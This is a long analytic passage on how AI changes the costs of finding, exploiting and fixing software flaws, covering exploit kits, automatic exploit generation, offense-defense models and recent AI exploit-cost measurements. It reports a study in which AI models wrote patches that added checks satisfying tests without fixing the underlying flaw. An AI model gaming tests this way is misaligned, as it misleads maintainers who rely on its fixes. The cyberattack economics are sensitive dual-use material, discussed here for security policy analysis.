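Cheaper computing lowers only the computing portion of fuzzing's cost. Suppose a company has already paid for the setup, spends $10,000 on computing, and finds 50 bugs that cost $1,000 each to sort and fix. The total is $60,000, and free computing would lower it only to $50,000. If the company uses its savings to try more inputs, it finds more bugs and pays more to sort and fix them.

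Linux developers had this problem before AI-written reports became common. Google's syzbot fuzzes the core of the operating system around the clock, and its public list has had hundreds of unfixed bugs for years. At least a fuzzer normally supplies the input that caused the failure, so a developer can reproduce it. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) puts OSS-Fuzz's false-alarm rate at close to zero.

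AI-written reports in 2025 were much less reliable. A maintainer often has to investigate a report to learn that it is false, and many maintainers are volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool curl, described the experience that July as "death by a thousand slops". Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a later change from mostly "slop" to high-quality reports, as models got better at finding real flaws, including by reading code without fuzzing.

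Better reports still take time to check. Over six months, Anthropic's models found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in important software, and people reviewed about 6,000 of them. At that pace, the remaining 23,000 would take almost two more years, even if the models found nothing else. Anthropic says human validation is its bottleneck. Checking reports before sending them saves maintainers time, but someone else has to do the checking. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects.

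Since July 2026, OSS-Fuzz has also sent maintainers AI-written patches for some of the bugs it finds. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that AI submissions are overwhelming maintainers, many of whom have received AI-written patches that took more effort to review than they were worth. Google therefore tests each patch automatically, withholds patches from projects that do not accept AI-written code, and has its own engineers review every patch during the trial period. This moves some of the work from volunteers to Google's staff, but the process still depends on people.

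The human review is warranted. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models of mid-2026 write patches for six serious vulnerabilities, with varying instructions and tools. Few patches closed every known way to exploit the flaw without accidentally changing something else, which was the study's standard for success. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. The researchers deliberately chose complex flaws, so the success rate on ordinary bugs is probably higher.

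A company with enough staff can speed up fixing bugs as well as finding them. Paganini (2026), in *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*, reports that Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two Chrome releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. Google used AI to find the bugs and help fix them, and it pays the engineers who work on Chrome. A volunteer who maintains a small library may get as many reports and have only evenings to deal with them.

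## Automatic exploit generation, 2003 to 2018

Before an attacker can use a bug, someone has to turn it into an exploit, which often means getting the program to run the attacker's instructions instead of just crashing. In the early 2000s this took a specialist hours to days. Over the next fifteen years, researchers and criminals packaged finished exploits so that many people could reuse one person's work. A few research groups also built programs that wrote exploits automatically, and some of those groups warned that attackers could soon do the same.

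### Packaged exploits

In 2003, the security researcher HD Moore released Metasploit, a free collection of exploits in a common format. Before Metasploit, published exploits were often code fragments that needed changes to work on someone else's computer. Users choose an exploit and, separately, what it should do once it gets in. Companies use Metasploit to test their own defenses, and attackers can use it too.

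Criminals developed a commercial equivalent for attacking web browsers, called an exploit kit. This software runs on a web server, checks each visitor's browser and tries an exploit that fits. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) dates these kits to at least 2006. At first customers bought a kit outright. The Phoenix kit cost $400 in late 2009 and $2,200 by 2012. The author of another kit, Blackhole, also rented out servers with everything installed, for $50 an hour or $500 a month. The customer supplied the visitors and the malicious software, and Blackhole's author kept the exploits up to date.

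Grier and colleagues examined 77,000 malicious web addresses and found that the Blackhole exploit kit accounted for 29% of them. The kits spread at least 32 families of malicious software, including spam programs and password stealers. With a kit, a gang that knew how to empty bank accounts no longer needed a member who understood browsers. The kit gave that gang a new capability, although the exploits in it were no better than before.

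Kits also made breaking in cheap. Screenshots of Blackhole's control panel suggested that 9% to 14% of visits ended in an infection, and one service paid website owners $0.80 to $3 for every thousand visitors they sent. At a success rate of about 10%, the traffic cost at most 3 cents per hijacked machine. Renting the kit cost extra, and the cheapest traffic probably produced fewer infections.

Kit authors mostly copied their exploits. In 2013 Dan Guido, who ran the security company Trail of Bits, analyzed 18 exploits from the 20 leading kits. According to Dark Reading's *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders* (2013), he traced the crucial code in each exploit to a security researcher, a security company's blog or a sophisticated espionage attack. Moore said kit authors had "no economic reason" to go out of their way to build new exploits.

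### Exploits from patches

Comparing a patched program with the old version can reveal the flaw that the patch fixes. In 2003 the discoverers of the flaw that the Blaster worm later used refused to publish any details. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) gives a first-hand account of working out the flaw from Microsoft's patch instead, while writing detection rules for a security product. By 2008 many security companies and some criminal groups did this regularly. The post estimated that after a patch for a major flaw, there was a good chance that somebody had a working exploit within 24 hours.

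That same year, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated part of the process in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*. Their system took the old and patched versions of a program and looked for an input that the patch was meant to stop. They tried it on five Microsoft programs and got an exploit for each. The fastest took 28 seconds and the slowest a little over six minutes, including the time to compare the two versions. As far as they knew, three of the five flaws had no published exploit.

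They were most worried about how companies distributed patches. Microsoft staggered its downloads to avoid overloading its servers, and it took about 24 hours for 80% of computers to check for a new patch. An attacker who received the patch early could have an exploit within minutes. A worm could then reach most vulnerable machines in a few more minutes, as Slammer had shown, before their owners could update.

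Brumley and colleagues suggested three remedies. Companies could disguise what a patch changes, let computers pass patches to one another so that everyone gets them sooner, or send patches out encrypted and publish the short key once most computers have a copy. Each idea has drawbacks. Encryption, for example, delays the fix for people attackers are already targeting, and a computer that is offline when the key comes out stays vulnerable.

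Brumley and colleagues counted any input that made a program do something unsafe as an exploit, so their results were less alarming than the word suggests. Three of the five exploits at first only crashed the program. To take control, the researchers had to repeat the attack until it happened to work. A fourth froze the whole computer, and the fifth read protected files. The method also worked only for flaws that a patch fixes by adding a missing check on the input.

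Errata Security objected that the system had automated one of the quickest steps, which rarely took an expert more than a couple of minutes. Getting data to the flawed part of a program was harder. Gaining control afterwards was easy about half the time, thanks to tools like Metasploit, but could otherwise take several days. Making a 5-minute step instant would shorten a 24-hour job by about 0.3%.

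The experiments partly support this objection. In most cases the researchers started from a sample input, such as an ordinary web page, that already used the flawed part of the program. But two of the exploits, one that read protected files and one that froze the computer, needed no further work. Errata Security also agreed that the danger was real, and thought 24 hours was already worryingly short even without the new system.

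### From source code to exploit

*AEG* (Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, 2011) described a system from Brumley's group that no longer needed a patch. It searched a program's source code for flaws, wrote an exploit that gave the attacker a command line on the machine, and ran the exploit to check that it worked. The researchers tested 14 open-source programs and got 16 exploits, two of them for flaws nobody had reported. Writing an exploit took about two minutes on average and 21 minutes at most. In a separate test, the system wrote 3,265 different exploits for a single flaw in an hour.

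Avgerinos and colleagues concluded that untrained attackers could now find new flaws and exploit them, contrary to what people had believed. Their evidence does not establish this. They chose the 14 programs they tested from public lists of software with known flaws, so the experiment did not measure how often the system would succeed on a random program. Nine of the programs were small. For six of the 16 exploits, the user had to give the system a hint about what the input should look like.

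Only two of the exploits worked over a network. The researchers classed the rest as local, which generally means that the attacker already has some access to the machine. They admitted that most attacks of the kind their two new flaws allowed were "not terribly exciting". They also did not try to overcome two common defenses. One prevents a program from running injected data as instructions, and the other shuffles the program's layout in memory. An up-to-date computer in 2011 would have had both.

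### A tournament for machines

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, hoped to use the same kind of automation for defense. In 2013 it launched the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for systems that find flaws, prove that they are real and patch them without human help. In the qualifying round of June 2015, each team's system received the same 131 programs, according to Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015), and seven teams went on to the final.

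The final took place in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016, and lasted 96 rounds over about nine hours. Each system had to attack its rivals' programs while keeping its own secure and running. The organizers multiplied each system's score by how well its programs kept working, so a system lost points if a bad patch broke them. The winner was Mayhem, from ForAllSecure, which Brumley and Avgerinos had co-founded. Communications of the ACM reports that Mayhem scored 270,042 points, about 3% more than the runner-up, and won $2 million despite having trouble keeping its programs running halfway through the contest. Mike Walker, who ran the contest, said in a DARPA (2016) announcement that it had proved "machine-speed, scalable cyber defense is indeed possible".

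Mayhem then competed against 14 human teams in the hacking tournament at DEF CON, a large security conference, and came last. Its final score was 72,047 points, and the winning team's was 113,555, according to the organizers, Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016). But Mayhem finished less than 2% behind the lowest-placed human team and was ahead of some human teams several times during the game.

The tournament was also easier for Mayhem than ordinary hacking would have been. The organizers had changed the game to use the same simplified operating system as DARPA's contest, since Mayhem could not have taken part otherwise. Programs could make only seven kinds of request to that system, while Linux allows hundreds. The result shows that a machine could nearly keep up with some of the world's best teams on artificial programs, but it is weak evidence of how Mayhem would have done against a web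 browser.

### How attackers used known flaws

While researchers were building these systems, others measured how attackers exploited software flaws in practice. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) used the antivirus company Symantec's records from 11 million computers to identify 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited between 2008 and 2011, before anyone disclosed them publicly. These attacks lasted 312 days on average, and 15 of the 18 vulnerabilities each affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers.

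After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. Some of the rise may come from a change in how Bilge and Dumitras counted attacks. Before disclosure they counted downloads of files later recognized as malicious, and afterwards they counted detections by antivirus software. This change could account for much of the smaller increases, but probably not the largest. Bilge and Dumitras think attackers were mainly reusing exploits already known to work. If so, attacks could multiply without exploits becoming any easier to write, because copying one took very little effort.

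However, attackers did this with very few vulnerabilities. Allodi, Massacci and Williams, in *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, cite earlier studies in which attacks on ordinary web users involved only about a hundred of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases, or 0.2%. This figure is probably too low, since records of attacks easily miss rare ones on carefully chosen victims. Even if the true number were ten times as high, attackers would have left 98% of these vulnerabilities unused.

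Attackers also kept using the same exploits for years. Allodi and colleagues compared successive attacks on the same software on the same computer, again with Symantec's data. The second attack was more likely to use a new vulnerability than the old one only when the attacks were more than two years apart. When they were about 1,000 days apart, roughly 20% of the second attacks still used the same exploit.

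### Why there was no flood

One explanation is that the automatic tools did not work on the software people actually used. The experiments support this, and so does a review by the security researcher Sean Heelan. In *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters*, he found that no system from DARPA's contest or earlier research let a person and a machine work on an exploit together, or used the reusable building blocks that human exploit writers rely on. Because the tools were weak, people still had to write exploits themselves, which kept exploits expensive. But experts could have written many more by hand, so the tools' weakness cannot fully explain why criminals passed over tens of thousands of published flaws.

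A better explanation is that criminals already had enough exploits. People patched slowly, so old exploits continued to work and a new one added few victims. Whether those extra victims made a new exploit worth buying depended on its price. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) reports that 89 exploits for 57 vulnerabilities were on sale in a Russian criminal market between 2010 and 2017, at prices from $150 to $8,000. Suppose a gang earns $5,000 a month, and a new exploit would increase that by 10% for six months. The exploit would earn the gang an extra $3,000, so it would be worth buying at $150 but not at $8,000.

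Allodi also found that criminals were less likely to use the more expensive exploits on a large scale. High prices may have put buyers off, or sellers may have charged more for exploits they offered to only a few customers, in which case the price did not cause the low use.

Internet Explorer provides better evidence that cost mattered. Allodi and colleagues found that criminals generally used only one exploit on a large scale for each version of a program. The only exception was Internet Explorer, where making a new exploit took little more than copying the old one and changing a few lines. Criminals could also afford new exploits when business was good. Krebs on Security's *Crimeware Author Funds Exploit Buying Spree* (January 2013) reported that Blackhole's author had begun buying custom exploits for a more expensive and exclusive kit. So criminals had "enough" exploits only at the prices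 of the time, and they would probably have used more if exploits had been cheaper.

Attackers were also limited by how much money they could make from hijacked machines. Spammers could already buy these machines for about 20 cents or less each, so even free exploits would have saved them very little and would not have brought them more customers or banks.

This argument applies to mass crime, but not to spies or others who attack a few valuable targets. Bilge and Dumitras cite prices of $5,000 to $500,000 for an undisclosed vulnerability. Few buyers could afford the most expensive ones, and those who could had good reason to use them sparingly so that nobody would notice and patch the flaws. Cheaper exploits would have made much more difference to these attackers than to spammers.

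Finally, more software began to update itself, which shortened the useful life of an exploit. There is little evidence that this held back attacks. Nappa, Johnson and colleagues wrote in *The Attack of the Clones* that exploits were still an important way to spread malware despite better updating. In Symantec's data, old exploits stayed in use for a long time, which suggests that many computers went unpatched for years.

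Where automatic updates worked, they relied on exploits being slow to make, regardless of what an exploit cost. Suppose every computer installs a patch as soon as it checks for one, and 80% check within 24 hours. If an attacker takes 24 hours to write an exploit, 20% of the computers are still vulnerable. If the attacker takes six minutes, the time the slowest of Brumley's five tests took, nearly all of them are vulnerable, about five times as many. The real difference would be smaller, because many people delay installing a patch after their computer downloads it.

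## Arguments about cheaper AI and misuse, 2018 to 2026

By 2018, researchers had been building automatic exploit writers for ten years, but attackers had made little visible use of them. Machine learning was improving quickly, though, and looked likely to take over many kinds of skilled work besides writing exploits. That raised the question of what attackers would do if most of their labor became cheap.

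### More attackers, more attacks, more targets

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) predicted that, unless defenses kept up, AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones, and change the typical character of attacks. More people would carry out familiar attacks, more often and against more targets. The new threats would be attacks that nobody could carry out by hand, such as steering every drone in a swarm. Attacks would typically become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace, and would more often exploit weaknesses in AI systems themselves.

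The argument that AI will expand existing threats is mainly about cost. Brundage and colleagues call an AI system efficient if it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable if adding computing power or copies lets it do the task many more times. An efficient system lets people carry out attacks they could not afford before. If the system is also scalable, people who could already afford the attacks can repeat them much more often. Targets that weren't worth the trouble then become worth attacking. None of this requires the AI to do the task better than a person. Apart from cost, Brundage and colleagues argue that attackers who act through a machine may be more willing to attack, because they are harder to identify and may feel less for their victims.

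All three kinds of expansion had already happened without modern AI. Blackhole let gangs without browser experts break into browsers, botnets multiplied the amount of spam, and Slammer's speed put less common programs at risk. These cases show that the mechanism is real, but the history doesn't support the assumption that any fall in cost will trigger it. Spammers, for example, were short of customers, so free exploits would have done little for them.

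The argument therefore works best for attacks limited by skilled labor. One is spear phishing, the main example used by Brundage and colleagues, in which the attacker researches one person and writes a message to fit. Ransomware may be another. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites research on the Conti ransomware group, which advertised jobs requiring considerable knowledge and training. A gang that is hiring would plausibly attack more if it had more staff, or software that could do the same work.

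### When both sides get better tools

Defenders can buy the cheaper tools too. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They treat a more efficient bug-finding tool as equivalent to more effort by both sides, so their model applies directly to efficiency gains.

In the model, a piece of software has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random and independently of the other. The defender fixes everything it finds. On average, the attacker is left with

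usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

Better tools for finding software flaws help the attacker until each side finds half of the flaws, and after that they help the defender. At first the two sides rarely find the same flaw, so the attacker can still use most of what it finds. Later the defender finds nearly all of the flaws, which leaves the attacker few to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe get the same pattern for ground invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps in its line and a large enough one can hold the whole border.

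The pattern depends on the defender being able to cover every point of attack, and on that coverage stopping the attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense meets the first condition. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through, which is 2.5 out of ten, or five out of twenty if both sides double their stocks. More investment keeps helping the attacker, because the ship can't fill the sky with interceptors. Spam filtering may be closer to this than to bug finding. A filter that misses 1% of spam lets through twice as much when the volume of spam doubles, even if its owner buys twice as many computers.

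Garfinkel and Dafoe assume in their model that discoveries grow in proportion to effort, but Böhme and Falk found that in fuzzing, each new bug takes exponentially more machines. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that diminishing returns leave the basic pattern intact, but the point where defenders start to benefit could then be very expensive to reach. Programmers also keep adding new flaws, so defenders win in the long run only if they find most of the flaws faster than new ones appear.

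However, discoveries are probably not independent. Fuzzers tend to find the same common bugs first, so an attacker with one machine has almost no chance of finding a new bug after the owner has run a thousand machines. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that the discoveries of highly optimized tools might overlap more than those of human experts, and calculated that this would favor the defender. Because one factor favored the attacker and the other the defender, they called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

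The model's weakest assumption is that finding a flaw removes it. The Slammer worm used a flaw that had been patched six months earlier. If both sides find all ten flaws but a fifth of the machines never get the patches, the attacker has no secret flaws left but can still use all ten on those machines. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* makes the related point that the result matters in practice only if companies invest in defense.

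*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models speed instead of effort. In its model, an attacker has to get past a series of defenses before one of them detects the intrusion. A small change in how fast defenders detect attackers, relative to how fast attackers get through, matters as much as an exponential change in the number of attacks. Defenders can also slow attacks down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions or by locking an account after failed logins. Attackers often choose to go slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms. The Slammer worm was an exception, since it harmed networks by sheer volume and had no reason to hide.

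### Who gets the capability first

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that both sides start searching at the same time. A defender with a head start does much better, and Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why some defenders might have one in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They examine the cost of training models, not of running them. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

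When training costs fall, more people can afford to train a model of a given quality (the access effect), and anyone with a fixed budget can train a better one (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues adapted both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to the amount of data that training requires.

Together, the two effects mean that the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Companies with moderate budgets reach them later, and individuals eventually do too, but by then the biggest spenders have something better. Suppose a capability first appears in a model that costs $100 million to train. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips delivered twice the performance per dollar about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every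 nine months. If both rates held, training a model with the same capability would cost $1 million after just over three and a half years, and $10,000 after just over seven.

While they are ahead, the leaders could use their better models to find and fix flaws before anyone else can exploit them. Brundage and colleagues had described a version of this in a fictional scenario. In it, improved fuzzers first strengthen the systems of large corporations and some governments, and organized criminals adopt the tools a year or two later. Fully patched computers mostly resist the criminals' ransomware, but it infects hundreds of millions of older phones, laptops and household devices.

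Pilz and colleagues list several ways the head start could shrink or become less useful. A leader may publish its model, or a spy may steal it, and then others can use it without paying for training. If further improvement stops making a practical difference, the followers catch up, although the leaders may still be able to run more copies. In some fields, a better model may not help the defender enough. For example, a weaker model might help someone design a toxin for which even a much stronger one can't easily find a cure.

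Software defenders have often had a long enough head start and wasted it. The fuzzing tool AFL could have found Heartbleed before it became public, and many owners of affected systems had still not installed the patch two years later. A better model would find flaws faster, but these delays came from people not searching or not updating.

### The marginal-risk test

How much harm a newly available model adds depends on what people could do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, designed a test for this. They were concerned with models whose parameters anyone can download, and compared them with closed models and older technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes the six steps:

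1. Specify the threat, meaning who would misuse the model and how.
2. Work out the existing risk without the model.
3. Work out the existing defenses.
4. Present evidence of the added risk.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The Storm botnet is a good case for trying the test. Suppose a free text generator had been available in 2008 to a botnet operator selling pills by email. The risk from pharmacy spam was already enormous, and the defenses were blacklists, which covered most of the hijacked machines, and filters of uneven quality. The added risk looks small, because one text served for millions of messages and writing it cost almost nothing. The generator might have helped spammers vary their wording to get past filters, but blacklists of addresses would have partly offset this. The largest uncertainty is whether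 better-written emails would have sold more pills, and Storm's few recorded sales can't settle that. On balance the test gives a low marginal risk and shows why, which a general warning about cheap text would not.

Anyone who claims added harm bears a heavy burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues examined research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams, biological weapons and cyberattacks, and found that most of it did not clearly assess marginal risk. The size of the risk in those cases was therefore unknown, not shown to be small. They did conclude that the marginal risk from automated vulnerability detection was low, citing experience with earlier digital technology, but they expected such judgments to change as models improved. That conclusion needs to be reassessed now that Anthropic's models find thousands of candidate vulnerabilities.

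The marginal risk test handles gradual efficiency gains poorly because its result depends on the baseline. Suppose ten models are released in turn, each making an attack 20% cheaper than the last. Each model adds little risk compared with its predecessor, but together they cut the cost of the attack by almost 90%. Someone who applies the test to each release separately could approve all ten, so the baseline has to stay fixed long enough to show the total reduction. This matters in practice because AI companies have written marginal risk into their safety rules.

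### Attacks made to measure

Carlini and colleagues start from the trade-off Herley described, between working hard on one valuable victim and treating millions of people alike. They argue that language models could let attackers tailor attacks to individuals at that larger scale, and they tested parts of the argument with models from early 2025.

One experiment compared language models with a conventional tool for detecting sensitive data, using half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company. The conventional tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% of what it flagged was correct. Without human help, a model also found blackmail material that a search for fixed patterns would miss, including evidence of an executive's affair.

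The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run on the whole collection, while the cheapest suitable language models cost about $60 to $100, or 40 to 67 cents per employee. Kit users could hijack a machine for a few cents in 2012, so reading the owner's email would have cost more than breaking in. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely, but they expected this to change. They pointed out that a small model already outperformed the original GPT-4 on this task at a hundredth of the price. Another hundredfold fall would bring the cost below a cent per person.

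The history of exploits supports one of their claims better than the other. They expect cheaper exploits to make small programs worth attacking, but mass criminals had already left tens of thousands of published flaws unused. They also claim that criminals could use a model to earn more from each victim. This would address what had held criminals back, the difficulty of making money from the machines they already controlled. A botnet operator with a million hijacked computers would gain much more from an extra dollar per victim than from another free exploit. Collecting that dollar might still be hard, as it was for the spammers who depended on three banks.

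Carlini and colleagues thought the models of the time would do little for governments, which already had the resources for sophisticated attacks. This fits the distinction between throughput uplift and capability uplift. However, even a government may attack more targets if each attack needs fewer of its experts.

### Why attackers might gain first

Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, expect attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short term. Their definition of marginal risk includes existing threats that AI amplifies as well as new ones, so a pure gain in efficiency counts. They classified each step of an attack by whether AI had no demonstrated effect, had worked in research, had appeared in real attacks, or was in large-scale use. Most of the AI attacks they found on software existed only in research, but attacks on people,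 such as phishing and fraud with faked voices or video, were already happening on a large scale. Defenders were using AI to detect threats but not yet widely to sort and fix vulnerabilities.

Guo and colleagues base their forecast partly on economics and partly on asymmetries between attackers and defenders. One asymmetry is that mistakes do more harm to defenders. An attacker cares about successes per dollar. If an attempt costs $1 and one in ten works, each success costs $10, and the nine failures may do the attacker no other harm. A hospital can't use a patching tool that breaks one program in ten, however cheap it is. So a model can be useful to an attacker well before it is reliable enough for a defender. DARPA's contest had the same imbalance, since a system lost points when its patches broke a program.

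Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that the short term is ambiguous, but they model only the search for flaws, where the two sides are roughly equal. Guo and colleagues make a stronger claim because they also consider what happens after a flaw is found, when the defender has more to do.

Events since then only partly support the forecast. Google's rapid fixes to Chrome show that a defender with money and staff can also gain early. The forecast fits volunteer maintainers better, and it fits organizations that are slow to install patches best. Guo and colleagues think the balance could eventually favor defenders, and they recommend giving defenders access to new models before everyone else. This would deliberately create the kind of head start that Pilz and colleagues describe.

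### Institutions and resilience

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking whether AI favors attackers or defenders is probably not very useful, because the aim is to shift the balance toward defense either way.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organizations change than on what the models can do. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. In that case, training models to behave well and keeping them from people who would misuse them will not be enough. Society will also need resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them, which they call the most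 neglected defense today.

Much of the history supports the case for resilience. Denial-of-service attacks grew far bigger after the attack on Dyn, but the bigger attacks did less visible damage once defenders had built up capacity. Resilience also works when nobody knows which model an attacker used, or whether they used one.

However, slow institutions do not restrain both sides equally. A criminal can try a new model without anyone's approval, while a hospital may need months to test an update. Attackers also have bottlenecks, such as their need for banks and trained staff, and these can limit harm for a long time. But where the slowest step is on the defenders' side, as with installing patches, organizations' slowness makes faster attacks dangerous. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would probably agree, since they want to reform institutions and not just rely on them.

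The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developing AI to defend against AI-enabled threats may also speed up attacks, and can shift the balance between attack and defence in ways that are hard to predict. For example, attackers can also use a model built to help owners find flaws in their systems. Many measures that worked in the past, such as spare network capacity, blacklists and automatic updates, don't carry this risk because they give attackers little to use.

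A more practical obstacle is cost. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing misuse and neglect how to respond when prevention fails. The paper proposes remedies drawn from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, including shared procedures and permanent bodies that agree on a response in advance. Mengesha argues that people invest too little in resilience because a few bear the costs while everyone shares the benefits. In the case of Mirai, manufacturers would have had to pay to give each camera its own password, while most of the benefit would have gone to other people, such as those trying to reach Twitter.

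## What finding and exploiting software flaws costs with AI, 2024 to 2026

Arguments that AI makes attacks cheaper depend on what attacks cost. By 2024, AI models were good enough at security work for researchers to start measuring some of these costs. The measurements are hard to compare because a price may cover one attempt, only the attempt that worked, or the whole search divided by the number of flaws found. The whole search can cost hundreds of times as much as the successful attempt. Most published prices also leave out the cost of the people who build the system and check its results.

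### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA followed its 2016 tournament with the two-year AI Cyber Challenge. The automated systems could now use language models, and they searched real open-source software in which the organizers had planted flaws. In the semifinal of August 2024, the systems found 37% of the planted flaws. In the final a year later, they found 54 of 63 (86%) and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives an average cost of about $152 per task. By comparison, companies pay outsiders hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a flaw.

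DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines the $152 as the cost per success, not per flaw found. A team could score a success by proving that a flaw existed, patching it, judging a bug report, or submitting several of these together. The seven teams spent $359,000 in the final, $82,000 of it on language models and the rest on other computing. The $152 probably covers only the language models. At that rate, $82,000 would have paid for about 540 successes, while $359,000 would have paid for about 2,360, which seems too many for seven teams and 63 planted flaws.

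Dividing the full $359,000 by the 72 different flaws gives about $5,000 per flaw. That overstates what one team would need, because all seven teams searched the same code and presumably found many of the same flaws. But the figure leaves out the cost of the engineers who spent up to two years building the systems. It also leaves out most of the $1.05 million in model credits that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated to help the teams prepare.

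After the final, DARPA offered the teams another $1.4 million to use their systems on important software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 more vulnerabilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If DARPA paid out the full amount, that is about $17,000 in prize money per vulnerability. This figure measures the prize, not what the teams spent. DARPA also looked at how they dealt with each project's maintainers, which takes people's time.

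### A profit of $109

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money without a human intermediary. Anyone who finds a flaw in one may be able to take the money, so researchers can put a dollar value on the flaw. In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, reported searching 2,849 recently launched contracts that had no known flaws and whose tokens each had at least $1,000 available for trading. They ran the search in a simulation, so no real money moved.

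OpenAI's GPT-5 examined every contract once, at an average cost of $1.22 per contract and $3,476 in total. It found two new flaws and wrote exploits worth $3,694. The average cost per flaw was $1,738 and the average revenue was $1,847, a profit of $109. Nearly all of the money was spent on contracts where the model found nothing.

Two flaws are too few to show that such a search is profitable. One was worth about $2,500, and if GPT-5 had missed it, the search would have lost over $2,000. The cost also excludes the researchers' own work, and the simulation had no rival attackers. Four days after the model found the smaller flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

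Because the margin was thin, profit was very sensitive to the price of each attempt. Halving that price would have cut the cost per flaw to $869 and raised the profit per flaw ninefold to $978, with the same two flaws.

Across four generations of Claude models, released over about six months, the median number of tokens in a successful exploit fell by 70.2% according to the study's text, or 65.8% according to a chart caption. The same budget would therefore buy about three times as many exploits. Both figures cover only the contracts that the models exploited and exclude failed attempts, which accounted for most of the cost of the search for new flaws.

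### Tokens instead of specialists

Sean Heelan, who had found the older exploit generators limited, tested two commercial models on the next step, turning a known flaw into a working exploit. The flaw was in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, and had no published exploit. Heelan reported in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026) that the models had written more than 40 different exploits for six versions of the task, with various defenses switched on. An attempt that used the full 30 million tokens cost about $30 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The hardest version took GPT-5.2 a little over three hours and $50, but Heelan ran four attempts at once and puts the true cost closer to $150.

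That was also the lowest price in the Russian exploit market that Allodi studied. The comparison slightly favors the models, because QuickJS has at most a tenth of the code of the equivalent part of Chrome or Firefox. The models' cost also excludes finding the flaw and the time of the expert who set up the test.

Heelan concluded that the number of tokens a group can process may soon limit its attacks more than the number of hackers it employs. For this to happen, a model must be able to search for a solution without help, and a program must be able to check the result. Exploit writing meets both conditions, since a program can test whether an exploit performs the forbidden action. The argument is weaker for moving around inside someone else's network, where one wrong step can alert the owner and end the attack, no matter how many tokens are left. Heelan acknowledges learning less about such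 tasks from the experiments.

### A $50 success in a $20,000 search

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it initially gave only to selected companies and open-source developers because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the cost of two searches. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. Several hundred runs on the video software FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and found several important flaws, one of them 16 years old.

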